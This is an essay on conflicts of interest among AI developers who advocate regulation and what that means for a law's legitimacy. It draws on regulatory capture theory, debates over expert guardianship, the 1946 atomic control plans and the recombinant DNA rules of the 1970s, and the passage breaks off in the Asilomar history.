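# Conflicts of interest in AI safety advocacy and the legitimacy of AI regulation

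## What a conflict of interest is and how it bears on legitimacy

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence rely heavily on advice from people who build it, fund it or study it for a living. Many of these advisers would gain or lose from the rules they discuss, and critics on several sides have argued that the resulting rules therefore do not deserve obedience. The dispute draws on older ideas from medical ethics, political theory and the economics of regulation.

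Suppose a company builds one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, making it what AI policy calls a frontier developer. It warns that models like its own could help someone make a biological weapon, and it asks the legislature to require every developer to run safety tests and publish risk plans. The company already has a large safety team that does most of this work, so the law would add little to its costs, but a rival with thirty employees would have to hire testers and lawyers before it could sell anything.

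These facts don't show whether the warning is true. The company's leaders may believe it, and the law may be a good one. But they would also profit from the law, and a legislator who cannot inspect the model has to decide how much that matters. The legislator faces the same problem when a firm that would lose from the law says the danger is exaggerated.

### Primary and secondary interests

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson set it out in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), published in the New England Journal of Medicine. As quoted in Spevick's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2003), the definition is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to have undue influence on professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare.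 An Institute of Medicine committee built on this in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), which made risk central to the definition. Under this version, a conflict exists when circumstances create a risk of undue influence, whether or not any influence occurs.

Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, objects that the new wording was unnecessary because the concept's meaning had long been clear and agreed in law and public policy. In law, a conflict ordinarily presupposes a duty to somebody, such as a trustee's duty to a beneficiary or a lawyer's to a client. It is less obvious what duty a company has betrayed when it lobbies for a law that suits it. A lobbyist who openly discloses who is paying has an interest but, strictly speaking, no conflict. The conflict begins when the company, or someone with a stake in it, asks lawmakers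 to rely on its judgment about public safety, for example as an expert witness or as the drafter of a technical standard. Anyone who takes on such a role also takes on the duty that comes with it, which public officials have from the start.

A conflict of interest is a situation, so pointing one out does not accuse anyone. The Institute of Medicine committee stresses this, noting that influence can work without a person being aware of it and that outsiders can rarely establish motives. A doctor who protests that money would never sway them is therefore denying something nobody has alleged. The Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest* summarises an article in which Archon Fung and Thompson reach the same conclusion about public office. They reject both the "honesty claim" (I am a person of integrity) and "motive denial" (I acted for good reasons), since officials may deceive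 themselves about their motives.

A third defence, that the interests of the company and the public coincide, fits AI companies best. Charlie Wilson, a former head of General Motors, told senators at a confirmation hearing in the 1950s that "what was good for our country was good for General Motors, and vice versa." Katie Couric Media's *What are Conflicts of Interest and What Can Be Done About Them?* treats the remark as a denial that any conflict existed. A company founded to make AI safe can say something similar, perhaps with more sincerity. But even if its interests match the public's nine times in ten, there is a conflict in the tenth case, and outsiders may not be able to tell which case they are looking at.

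Conflicts of interest can also be defined too broadly. Fung and Thompson cite an education economist who could not work on federal student loan policy under ethics rules because she, like tens of millions of other Americans, had student debt. Such rules deter capable people and discredit sensible ones. The Institute of Medicine committee likewise warns against making "perceived" conflict a separate offence, because people could then question proper conduct on the basis of uninformed suspicion.

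### What the parties stand to gain

Secondary interests are mostly legitimate, even desirable. They become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. At least five kinds bear on AI regulation:

- Equity. The Institute of Medicine committee's example is a stake in a small biotechnology company, whose value may hang on the results of a clinical trial. An AI researcher who holds shares in a developer and testifies for a law that would raise their price is in much the same position.
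- Protection from rivals. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote the economist W. Kip Viscusi on the American workplace standard for cotton dust. Large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied with it, presumably, Viscusi thought, because the capital cost kept newcomers out.
- Grants and jobs. Carpenter and Moss also mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left for a vice-presidency at a regulated company. In AI the same worry attaches to a researcher whose next grant depends on a funder's belief that the technology is dangerous.
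- Authority. Experts who call for a licensing board may expect to sit on it, and officials who call for a new agency may expect to run it.
- Vindication of one's views. Another National Academies report lists intellectual attachment to a scientific theory as a possible source of conflict. Someone who has predicted an AI catastrophe for twenty years has a reason to welcome a law that treats the prediction as sound. Someone who has spent those years calling it a fantasy has a reason to fight the law.

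Conflict rules concentrate on money because, according to the committee, money is easier to measure and compare than prestige, which makes rules about it easier to apply fairly. Money is not necessarily more corrupting. The Office of Research Integrity, a US government body, observes that non-financial conflicts occur throughout academic research. In AI policy, disclosure forms therefore record a shareholder's interest but miss that of someone whose reputation depends on their predictions about AI.

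The committee also judges a conflict's severity by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The harm depends on the importance of the primary interest, the number of people affected, and whether anyone holds the decision-maker to account. By these measures, the frontier developer in the opening case has a severe conflict, because its stake could be worth billions, it decides which test results outsiders see, and the law would affect a whole industry. An academic who has a small consulting fee and comments on the same bill from public documents has a mild conflict.

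A severe conflict of interest need not exclude someone. The committee would sometimes let a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery help design an early clinical trial, because the trial may not be safe without that scientist's knowledge. The case for hearing frontier developers is similar and depends on similar conditions. The expected benefit has to exceed the risk, and safeguards have to reduce the risk.

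### Which kind of legitimacy suffers

The word "legitimacy" has two senses, and arguments about AI rules often switch between them. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) calls an institution legitimate in the normative sense when it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense (perceived legitimacy) when people widely believe that it has this right. The sociologist Max Weber used the word only for the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that Weber thought this belief makes a social order more stable than self-interest or habit can. Either kind of legitimacy can exist without the other, since the public may trust a rule that an industry wrote for itself or distrust a fair one.

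Buchanan and Keohane add that people subject to a legitimate institution have "content-independent" reasons to comply, which hold whatever those people think of a particular rule. They also argue that an institution can be legitimate without being perfectly just, and that the right response to its flaws is reform rather than rejection.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy, and Vivien Schmidt added a third in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013). Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and their representatives' responsiveness to them. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve the problem. Throughput legitimacy, Schmidt's addition, comes from a policymaking process that is effective, transparent, and open to different groups, and whose participants are accountable. For an AI safety bill, input is the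 vote and the public demand behind it, output is the harm the law prevents, and throughput covers who drafted the text, who got a hearing, and what the drafters disclosed about themselves.

Input and output legitimacy can partly substitute for each other, since good results may make up for thin participation. Schmidt and Wood (2019) argue in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* that throughput, the quality of the process, works differently. An excellent process cannot rescue a bad policy or replace citizens' participation, but a defective process casts doubt on both. Schmidt lists biased practices among these defects.

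Now suppose the company in the opening case is right that its model is dangerous and that the law it proposes is the best available. Output legitimacy is then intact by assumption. Input legitimacy may be intact too, if elected legislators debated the bill and voted for it knowing who wanted it. Throughput legitimacy suffers, because a party with a stake in the outcome supplied the evidence or the wording. This also affects how people see the output. The Institute of Medicine committee observes the same in medicine, where even valid research may not be accepted if secondary interests were prominent when it was done.

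AI safety law is especially exposed to this because its main purpose is to prevent disasters, and nobody can count the disasters it prevents. Schmidt and Wood consider throughput indispensable where results are indeterminate in the short term, and catastrophe prevention fits that description about as well as any policy could.

Whether correct but conflicted advice also harms normative legitimacy depends on what the legislature did with it. If opposing witnesses testified and independent experts repeated the company's tests, the conflict does little to weaken the law's claim to obedience. If the legislature copied the company's text unexamined, the law is good only by luck, and citizens who cannot judge its content themselves have less reason to defer to it. Buchanan and Keohane's account requires that kind of deference, given without judging the content. Schmidt's claims about perception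 rest on theory and on the European Union's experience, and experiments on disclosure test them more directly.

### Capture, and the test for proving it

Critics of a company that asks for regulation usually accuse it of regulatory capture, which is regulation that serves the regulated industry, or another special interest, at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in 1971, writing that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Capture arises from a difference in incentives. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth a fortune to each of a few firms and cost each consumer a few dollars, so the firms organise and the consumers do not. Dickinson applies this argument to AI and expects technology-specific laws to entrench the largest companies,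 which is one reason for preferring the general law of fraud, contract and liability. In 2025, critics accused Anthropic, a frontier developer, of this kind of capture.

Stigler also proposed inferring a regulation's real purpose from who gained by it, since he considered announced goals unreliable. Carpenter and Moss think the theory goes wrong here. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will always find some. The cotton dust case has the same weakness. Firms may have stopped opposing the standard because it protected them, but a rule can also last because of inertia, because American lawmaking offers many chances to block a change, or because the public likes it.

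Their own definition requires that regulation move consistently away from the public interest and toward the industry's, through the industry's intent and action. To establish capture, a critic should:

1. state what the public interest is, in a form that argument or evidence could defeat;
2. show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry's interest; and
3. show that the industry meant to cause the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

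The company in the opening case fails none of these merely by benefiting from the law. If the tests prevent enough harm to outweigh their drawbacks, including the loss of some small competitors, then the law serves the public and the company's advantage is a by-product. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with a wholly new policy and agency, from weak capture, where special interests have reduced the benefit of regulation but some remains. If the company's lobbyists added a needless paperwork requirement that burdened only small firms, and the rest of the law still did more good than harm, that would be weak capture, and the sensible remedy would be to remove the requirement and keep the law.

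The test is hard to meet, and its authors admit that requiring proof of intent may make them miss real cases. They accept this because they think false alarms are far more common. That tradeoff is open to question in an industry that lobbies largely in private. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, drop the intent requirement and ask only whether industry influence led to an outcome against the public interest.

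Either way, somebody has to define the public interest. Engstrom (2013) calls this the obvious problem with the standard definition, since any charge of capture implies a view of what policy would have been without it. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that capture could be defined as departure from what the legislature intended in a statute. This works for an agency that applies an existing law, but not for a dispute over which law to pass. Wei and colleagues ran into this difficulty in early 2024, when they collected 14 different goals for AI regulation in 17 interviews with AI policy experts. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, far more than any other goal.

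Most of the experts in those interviews feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none, which complicates the view that incumbents want strict rules. Most also did not think that capture had already happened in the United States. The sample is small and excludes anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The finding is still useful because a company distorts policy when it lobbies to kill a good law, as well as when it lobbies for a bad one.

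People who allege regulatory capture have interests too. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* covers 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. Interest groups that took part in the same rulemaking disagreed about whether it was captured, even when given a common definition, and those that didn't get what they wanted were more likely to say it was. Wei and colleagues suspect something similar in AI, and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among their examples.

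### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's theory of regulation leaves more room than Stigler's for people who sincerely believe in the rules they support. Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations as a government economist in the 1970s. He expected industries to oppose costly rules, but some industry representatives feared that the economists would succeed in getting rid of the rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the Sunday closing laws of the American South. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because the laws shut every legal competitor for a day. A politician could vote for the laws on the Baptists' moral grounds and keep the bootleggers' support.

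Yandle later called the theory ["perhaps novel but crude"](#)

 in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), though economists and lawyers had by then applied it to subjects as distant as antitrust and the North American trade agreement. It explains why some rules pass and why they last. It does not say whether they are good. Alcohol did as much or as little harm on a Sunday whoever profited from the ban, and a legislator who learned about the bootleggers would have learned nothing about drink.

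The bootleggers' interest does matter when judging the form of the rule. They gain from a ban on legal sales but not from a campaign that persuades people to drink less, while a Baptist might be happy with either. So it makes sense to ask whether another version of an AI safety proposal would protect the public equally well without favouring the company that proposed it. If the company resists such a version, its resistance is better evidence of a bootlegger's motive than the size of its gain.

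The metaphor also fits AI less well. Yandle's coalition had two separate groups, and one could at least ask which of them a speaker belonged to. In AI, the same person can be both Baptist and bootlegger. An employee of a frontier developer may sincerely fear the technology and also hold shares that rise when the company's proposals become law, and may not know which motive is behind what they say.

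### Judging the argument or the speaker

An old objection to this is that a claim is true or false regardless of who makes it. Logicians call rejecting a claim because of its source the genetic fallacy. If the company's case for safety testing is sound, its shareholders' interests do not make it unsound. On this view, legislators should judge the argument and ignore the company's financial interests.

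Evidence of a conflict of interest is a reason to give a statement less weight, but it isn't evidence that the statement is false. Much of the criticism in AI policy fails for this reason. A legislator who entirely discounts an AI company's warning about a danger has no more reason to believe in the danger, or to dismiss it, than before hearing the warning.

However, the objection assumes that the listener can check the argument. The Institute of Medicine committee considers the doctor's version of the objection, "Judge my decision", and replies that many of the people affected by a decision cannot judge it. Those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with plausible reasons on each side, and whether people accept them may depend on whether they trust the person who decided.

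Much of what a frontier developer tells a legislature has to be taken on trust. When the company reports that its unreleased model gave useful help with a dangerous pathogen in internal tests, outsiders have only its word until someone else repeats the tests, so its interests bear on how far to believe the report. Those interests hardly matter when the company argues that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms, because anyone can examine that argument.

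Having a financial interest does not always count against a speaker. A warning about one's own product normally reduces sales, and listeners are right to give extra credit to a statement that hurts the person making it. Economists call such a statement a costly signal, which shows sincerity because an insincere person would be unwilling to take the loss. But if the warning supports a law that burdens rivals more than the company, the company loses less by giving it and may even profit. How much credit the warning deserves then depends on calculations that usually only the company can do.

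Independent checking avoids the problem because others can examine the claims instead of relying on testimony. The committee adds that the reviewers must be effective and independent, and must have no conflicts of their own. Such reviewers are hard to find in a young field, where many of the people able to test a frontier model have worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or have staked their reputations on particular results.

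## Should the people who know most decide? The debate over guardianship

When few people can judge a danger and most of them have some stake in it, a legislature can question them and decide for itself, or it can let them decide. Political theorists call the second option guardianship, meaning rule by people thought to have superior knowledge and virtue instead of by citizens and their representatives. Hardly anyone in AI policy asks for guardianship by name, but proposals to let a board of experts license AI models or halt their training rest on part of the same reasoning. The objections to guardianship help explain why an expert's financial interests matter far more in some roles than in others.

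### The case for letting experts rule

The best-known argument for guardianship is the story of a ship that Plato tells in *The Republic*, a dialogue included in *The Complete Plato*. The captain is taller and stronger than any of the crew but slightly deaf, short-sighted and not much good at navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, and each thinks he has a right to, though none has learned how. A true pilot would have to study the seasons, the stars and the winds, but Plato expects these sailors to call such a man a star-gazer and a good-for-nothing. Readers usually take the captain for the people of a democracy and the sailors for its politicians. In the same dialogue, Socrates would entrust the state only to people of quick mind and good character, once age and education have matured them.

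Guardianship can be defended without contempt for ordinary people. Robert Dahl, a political scientist and guardianship's leading modern critic, points out in *On Democracy* (1998) that guardians could regard everyone's interests as equal and claim only to know better how to serve them. He thought the comparison between guardians and other experts was persuasive at first sight. People trust doctors and pilots with their lives, and most regret some decisions they made for themselves.

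The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a milder version in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), which begins with three juries. One ignores the evidence, one decides on the basis of a conspiracy theory, and one convicts a man for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that none of these defendants has a duty to accept the verdict, even if it happens to be correct or the same jurors decided their other cases well. He draws from this a "competence principle": it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision that is made incompetently or by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body.

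Like verdicts, government decisions have high stakes, and nobody can opt out of them. Brennan therefore applies the principle to police officers, judges, politicians and voters. He would keep elections but restrict the vote to citizens who can demonstrate competence, a moderate form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. On this reasoning, a legislature that voted on an AI licensing bill without knowing what the licences covered would be like the first jury.

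Better-informed voters may not be enough to deal with some dangers, because the public may lack the understanding, time and information to debate a risk that is technical, fast-moving and secret. Dahl himself wrote in 1953, in an essay excerpted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the American envoy Bernard Baruch warned the United Nations that "the bomb does not wait upon debate." He estimated that once atomic knowledge and plants had spread, a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months. People now make similar arguments about AI. Few legislators can evaluate a frontier model, new capabilities can arrive faster than a bill can pass, and publishing the details of a dangerous capability may help someone use it.

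### Dahl's reply

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture adapted from the book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) accepts that probably no other area of policy supports guardianship better than nuclear weapons, but argues against it even there. Guardians would need to combine moral understanding, technical knowledge, and virtue, by which Dahl means the ability and the will to pursue the public good.

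Nuclear policy raises many moral questions, such as whether a country may threaten something it would be monstrous to do, whether firing back would achieve anything except revenge if Soviet missiles were already in the air, and whether surrender would ever be better than fighting on. America's Catholic bishops raised several such questions in a 1983 pastoral letter, and according to Dahl even the bishops' harshest critics accepted that nuclear decisions require moral judgment. He saw no reason to think the few people who made those decisions were especially good at moral judgment, and their specialised work might even have dulled their moral sense.

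Technical knowledge also covers less than it seems to. Experts acquire it by specialising, which leaves them ignorant of most of what a government decides. Dahl suggests testing anyone who claims to have a general science of ruling by asking for their policies in a dozen fields and letting the specialists in each field examine the answers. Experts also rely on assumptions about how the world works that no science has established. When American planners decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, many critics predicted from common sense that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, which made arms control harder, and by the time of Dahl's lecture the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to single warheads.

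Dahl thought that research on decisions under risk had exposed a flaw in guardianship that older philosophers could not have seen. He borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a new flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Each saves 200 on average. Most people prefer the certain programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but prefer the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. Sophisticated respondents change their preference as often as naive ones.

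In nuclear strategy, the odds are also unknown. Dahl imagines one strategy that probably prevents war but would kill almost every American if it failed, and another that is less likely to prevent war but would kill about a quarter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of war is 5 percent under the first strategy and 20 percent under the second. Expected deaths are then about 5 percent of the population in both cases. The first strategy offers a better chance that nobody dies (95 percent against 80), while the second avoids the 5 percent risk of losing almost the whole population, and knowing how missiles work does not help anyone choose between them.

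An AI company faces the same limit when it declares a model safe enough to release. Its scientists may be able to estimate how much the model raises the chance of a biological attack. But how much extra risk to accept for faster medical research is a question about values, and the people who would bear the risk have at least as good a claim to answer it as the scientists do.

Dahl's argument about virtue depends on the difference between delegating authority and alienating it, or giving it up permanently. He admits that officials often abuse delegated authority, but the people can take it back. Under guardianship they could do so only by revolution, so the guardians would have to remain virtuous indefinitely. Dahl thought the twentieth century's authoritarian regimes, which claimed to be the only true guardians of the common good, gave little reason to expect this. Subordinates distorted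 the information that reached the rulers, and no regime found a satisfactory way to select guardians, train them or remove the bad ones.

Dahl's *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) gave one chapter to guardianship and another to criticising it. His later *On Democracy* illustrated the central distinction with a patient who may follow a doctor's recommendation without giving the doctor power to impose the treatment. Experts may likewise be fit to serve as the public's agents but unfit to rule it.

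### Why being right does not confer authority

Dahl doubts that anyone has all the qualities a guardian needs. The philosopher David Estlund is willing to suppose that somebody knows best and asks what would follow. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them. *Authority and Expertise* notes that if nobody could be better at politics than anyone else, it would be hard to make sense of how people criticise politicians or choose between candidates.

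Estlund argues that knowing better does not give someone the right to rule. He calls the mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, which the patient gives because of the doctor's expertise. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Estlund uses the example of religion to show why expertise cannot be that basis. Suppose one religion is true and has political implications. If knowledge conferred authority, its believers would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people who sincerely but mistakenly doubt them.

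Estlund (2009) concludes that nobody has authority over others without a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He adapted this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, replacing Rawls's "reasonable" with a blander word to avoid misleading associations. A racist's objection to equal rights doesn't qualify, and neither does the objection of someone who simply wants to dominate others. But a point of view can qualify without being true, so a sensible person's mistaken doubt about an expert can still defeat the expert's claim to rule.

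Estlund's terms differ from those of other writers on legitimacy. He uses "authority" to mean the moral power to create duties by issuing commands, and "legitimacy" to mean the moral permissibility of enforcing those commands. Buchanan and Keohane's "normative legitimacy," the right to rule, roughly covers both.

Knowledge still matters in his theory. If democracy's only merit were fairness, a country could replace elections with coin flips, which are equally fair and much cheaper. He compares democracy to a jury trial, where a proper verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to find the truth. Democracy has to make better decisions than chance would, and better decisions than any other procedure that all qualified points of view could accept. A panel of experts might be more accurate, but that would not give it authority over people who reasonably doubt its judgment.

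### The guardians' answers

Defenders of expert rule can answer Dahl by applying his standards to voters, who have not worked out the ethics of nuclear deterrence either. A reader commenting at Econlib (2011) answered Estlund's objection in the same way, arguing that being a non-expert doesn't justify having power over others any more than being an expert does.

They also have an old answer to the worry about virtue. In *The Republic of Plato*, guardians may own no gold or silver and only the private property they strictly need, because Plato thought that owning land and money would turn them into the citizens' enemies. This is an extreme form of divestment, which means giving up the financial stake that creates a conflict of interest. It would not remove a guardian's love of power or wish to see their own predictions come true.

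Brennan's proposal avoids some of Dahl's criticism because it keeps elections, so qualified voters could still remove a bad government. Dahl's complaint about permanently losing control still applies to people who fail to qualify, because they could not vote the government out.

Brennan's reply to Estlund is more original, and the economist Bryan Caplan singles it out for praise in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan's "anti-authority tenet" holds that incompetent people should not be able to impose their power on others, not that experts deserve power because they are experts. He grants that a restricted vote seems to fail Estlund's test of acceptability, but thinks universal suffrage is the greater injustice. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, also rejects Estlund's argument as a complete defence, because it does not rule out every form of epistocracy.

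The anti-authority tenet answers the charge of committing a fallacy, but building a political system on it is harder. Somebody would have to write the competence test, choose its subjects and set the pass mark, and others could reasonably dispute that person's claim to expertise. If employees of AI companies wrote the questions about AI, for instance, anyone afraid of those companies would have good reason to distrust the results.

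Dahl agrees that modern governments cannot make satisfactory decisions without specialists. He says that how to depend on them while keeping citizens politically equal is a serious problem, but he sets it aside in *On Democracy* without solving it.

### Where a conflict of interest enters

When an engineer owns shares in a frontier developer, the public has a reason to doubt the engineer's virtue, which guardianship assumes, though not their technical knowledge. Dahl includes incorruptibility among the requirements of governing and describes it as an inflexible dedication to the public good over benefits for oneself or one's group. The engineer may well have that dedication, but guardianship would require the public to trust permanently that they do, despite the shares.

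The same stake matters under Estlund's test, which requires much less proof. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund considers giving college graduates or economists more political power. He doesn't say whether there is strong reason to doubt their judgment, but argues that it is enough that some reasonable citizens could doubt it. Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe two standard objections of this kind to epistocracy: people will reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and the experts may be biased, perhaps unintentionally. Objections based on bias are often speculative, but a financial interest makes them specific because a citizen can name the company and perhaps the value of the shares.

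Defenders of AI companies are correct that a conflict of interest doesn't prove bias and that a conflicted person may be right. Critics can also be correct that conflicted people should not be in charge, because a conflict that gives a legislator only a modest reason to discount a warning can be a sufficient reason to deny the person giving it any power to decide. The same applies to an investor who expects to lose money from regulation and asks politicians to trust the investor's judgment that there is no danger.

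Brennan's principle leads to a similar result. Courts remove biased jurors as well as ignorant ones, and Brennan treats corruption as a ground for overturning a verdict. A licensing board whose members owned shares in the applicants would be competent in one sense but still resemble a jury that a court should dismiss.

This argument does not settle how remote an interest can be before suspicion of it becomes unreasonable, because Estlund leaves the list of disqualified viewpoints largely open. Elected politicians also have conflicts of interest, including dependence on donors, but they differ from guardians in that voters can remove them without proving that a donation changed a vote.

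### Advice, delegated power and guardianship

How much independence an expert needs therefore depends on the role. An adviser offers evidence and recommendations but somebody else decides, so a conflict of interest is tolerable if the listener knows about it, can check the important claims, and also hears from people whose interests differ. In the 1970s, a citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, heard scientists on genetic engineering in this way. Anthropic's draft federal bill and the proposal by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace AI development are advice as long as Congress is free to reject them.

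A body with delegated power, such as a drug regulator, makes binding decisions within limits set by a legislature. It needs more independence than an adviser because its mistakes take effect before anyone can correct them. Its members should hold no stake in the companies they regulate, and they should stay out of any decision in which they have another conflict of interest. The legislature also has to be able to overrule the body in practice, so it needs to see the evidence and have staff who can understand it.

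No amount of independence would be enough for guardians, because nobody could remove them if they later acquired a conflict of interest. Citizens would need to be sure, before giving up control, that the guardians and their successors would remain independent, and nobody can assure them of that.

An adviser can also gradually become a decision-maker without any change in the law. If a government agency has the authority to overrule an AI company but relies on the company for every measurement, its officials will find it hard to disagree, and the company's advice will begin to work like a decision. Monitoring by outsiders with their own access to the models is one way to prevent this. Secrecy makes the shift more likely, as the first attempt to control atomic energy illustrates.

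### The atomic plans of 1946

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study safeguards for atomic energy. Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, and Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen the government's wartime research. The committee named five consultants to do the detailed work. David Lilienthal, head of the publicly owned Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. Another consultant was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. The other three came from private industry: Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company; Charles Thomas, vice president and technical director of the Monsanto Chemical Company; and Harry Winne, a vice president of General Electric.

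*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would take over the dangerous activities, from uranium supplies to explosives, and leave the safer ones to nations and private bodies. Acheson's committee listed the consultants' employers in its covering letter but did not discuss what those companies might gain or lose. Their interests are hard to infer from the plan, because private firms could not have owned plants that made bomb material but might have profited from reactors and research that the Authority licensed.

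The national interest was easier to see. All ten members of the two panels were Americans, none held elected office, and several had helped create the monopoly the plan was meant to end. The consultants reported that they had begun far apart and reached complete agreement after a month of studying the facts, and they believed others would do the same. But they withheld some of those facts for security reasons, so neither Soviet nor American readers could repeat the exercise.

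Within the United States the report was advice, and its authors treated it that way. Byrnes published it as a basis for discussion, not as policy. The consultants distinguished steps the plan required in a fixed order from steps whose timing affected only whether nations would accept it, and left the second kind to negotiation. Acheson's committee likewise left the date for ending bomb production to the government's constitutional processes. But those processes were accountable only to Americans. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues more generally that control of nuclear weapons within one state cannot be fully democratic, because people elsewhere whom the weapons would affect have no say.

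Baruch presented the official American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. *The Manhattan Project* traces it to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which Oppenheimer had largely shaped. Baruch stressed punishment, and insisted that no great power should be able to veto it when a violation occurred. The plan's international Authority would also have had the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, since Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge and to use that lead to decide which activities were dangerous. Governments would have delegated this power by treaty. But they would have found it hard to check the Authority's judgment if nobody else could lawfully do the research, and this made the plan somewhat like guardianship.

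While the system was being built, the United States would have kept a great deal:

- Its bombs, until controls and punishments were working. Baruch offered to stop production and dispose of existing bombs only then.
- Its production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and its laboratory at Los Alamos, until a negotiated schedule required their closure or transfer to the Authority.
- Its most sensitive knowledge. Disclosure would go by stages, and Acheson's committee thought that the construction of the bomb could wait until the last one.

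Barnard and colleagues openly acknowledged that the facilities would remain on American soil throughout the transition, so if the plan broke down the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons." Because the Authority's first job would be to gain control of raw materials, the Soviet Union would have had to open its uranium deposits to an international body while the United States still had the only bombs.

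The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan on July 24. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), a Russian account, explains that the new body would have decided by majority vote outside the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and that the United States could count on the majority. It seemed to Moscow that the United States would decide when to give up its own monopoly, while its friends judged whether everyone else had complied.

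The American offer was still substantial, and Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the plan revolutionary. But the offer to surrender the country's most powerful weapon was weaker evidence of good faith than it seemed, because the consultants expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years anyway. Bush and Conant had expected the lead to last only three or four years.

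Soviet leaders had interests of their own. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Reversing the order, so that the United States disarmed before anyone inspected Soviet territory, would have favoured Moscow just as clearly. Baruch had ruled out a simple ban because he thought nobody would trust one without guarantees. A schedule in which both sides gave something up at each stage might have been fairer, but given Stalin's doubts, we cannot know whether he would have accepted it.

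## Scientists who regulated their own work: recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1977

The atomic plans of 1946 were never adopted, so nobody learned how an international body of experts would have used its power. Molecular biologists got much further in the 1970s. They wrote safety rules for their own experiments, and a federal committee adopted them the next day. The biologists understood the experiments better than anyone else, but they also wanted to continue them, and Stanford University had applied for a patent on a method that two of them invented.

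Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. They put the result into a host cell, often a bacterium, which copies the new DNA as it multiplies and may also make the protein that an added gene encodes.

### A letter to their own profession

The worry began with a proposed experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course in 1971 that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment that autumn. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981, and took part in many of the later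 events he describes.

By 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had found a simple way to splice DNA and copy it in bacteria. After Boyer talked about the work at a conference that June, participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids (small rings of DNA that can pass between bacteria) or similar carriers. The eleven signatories also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were acting on "potential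 rather than demonstrated risk."

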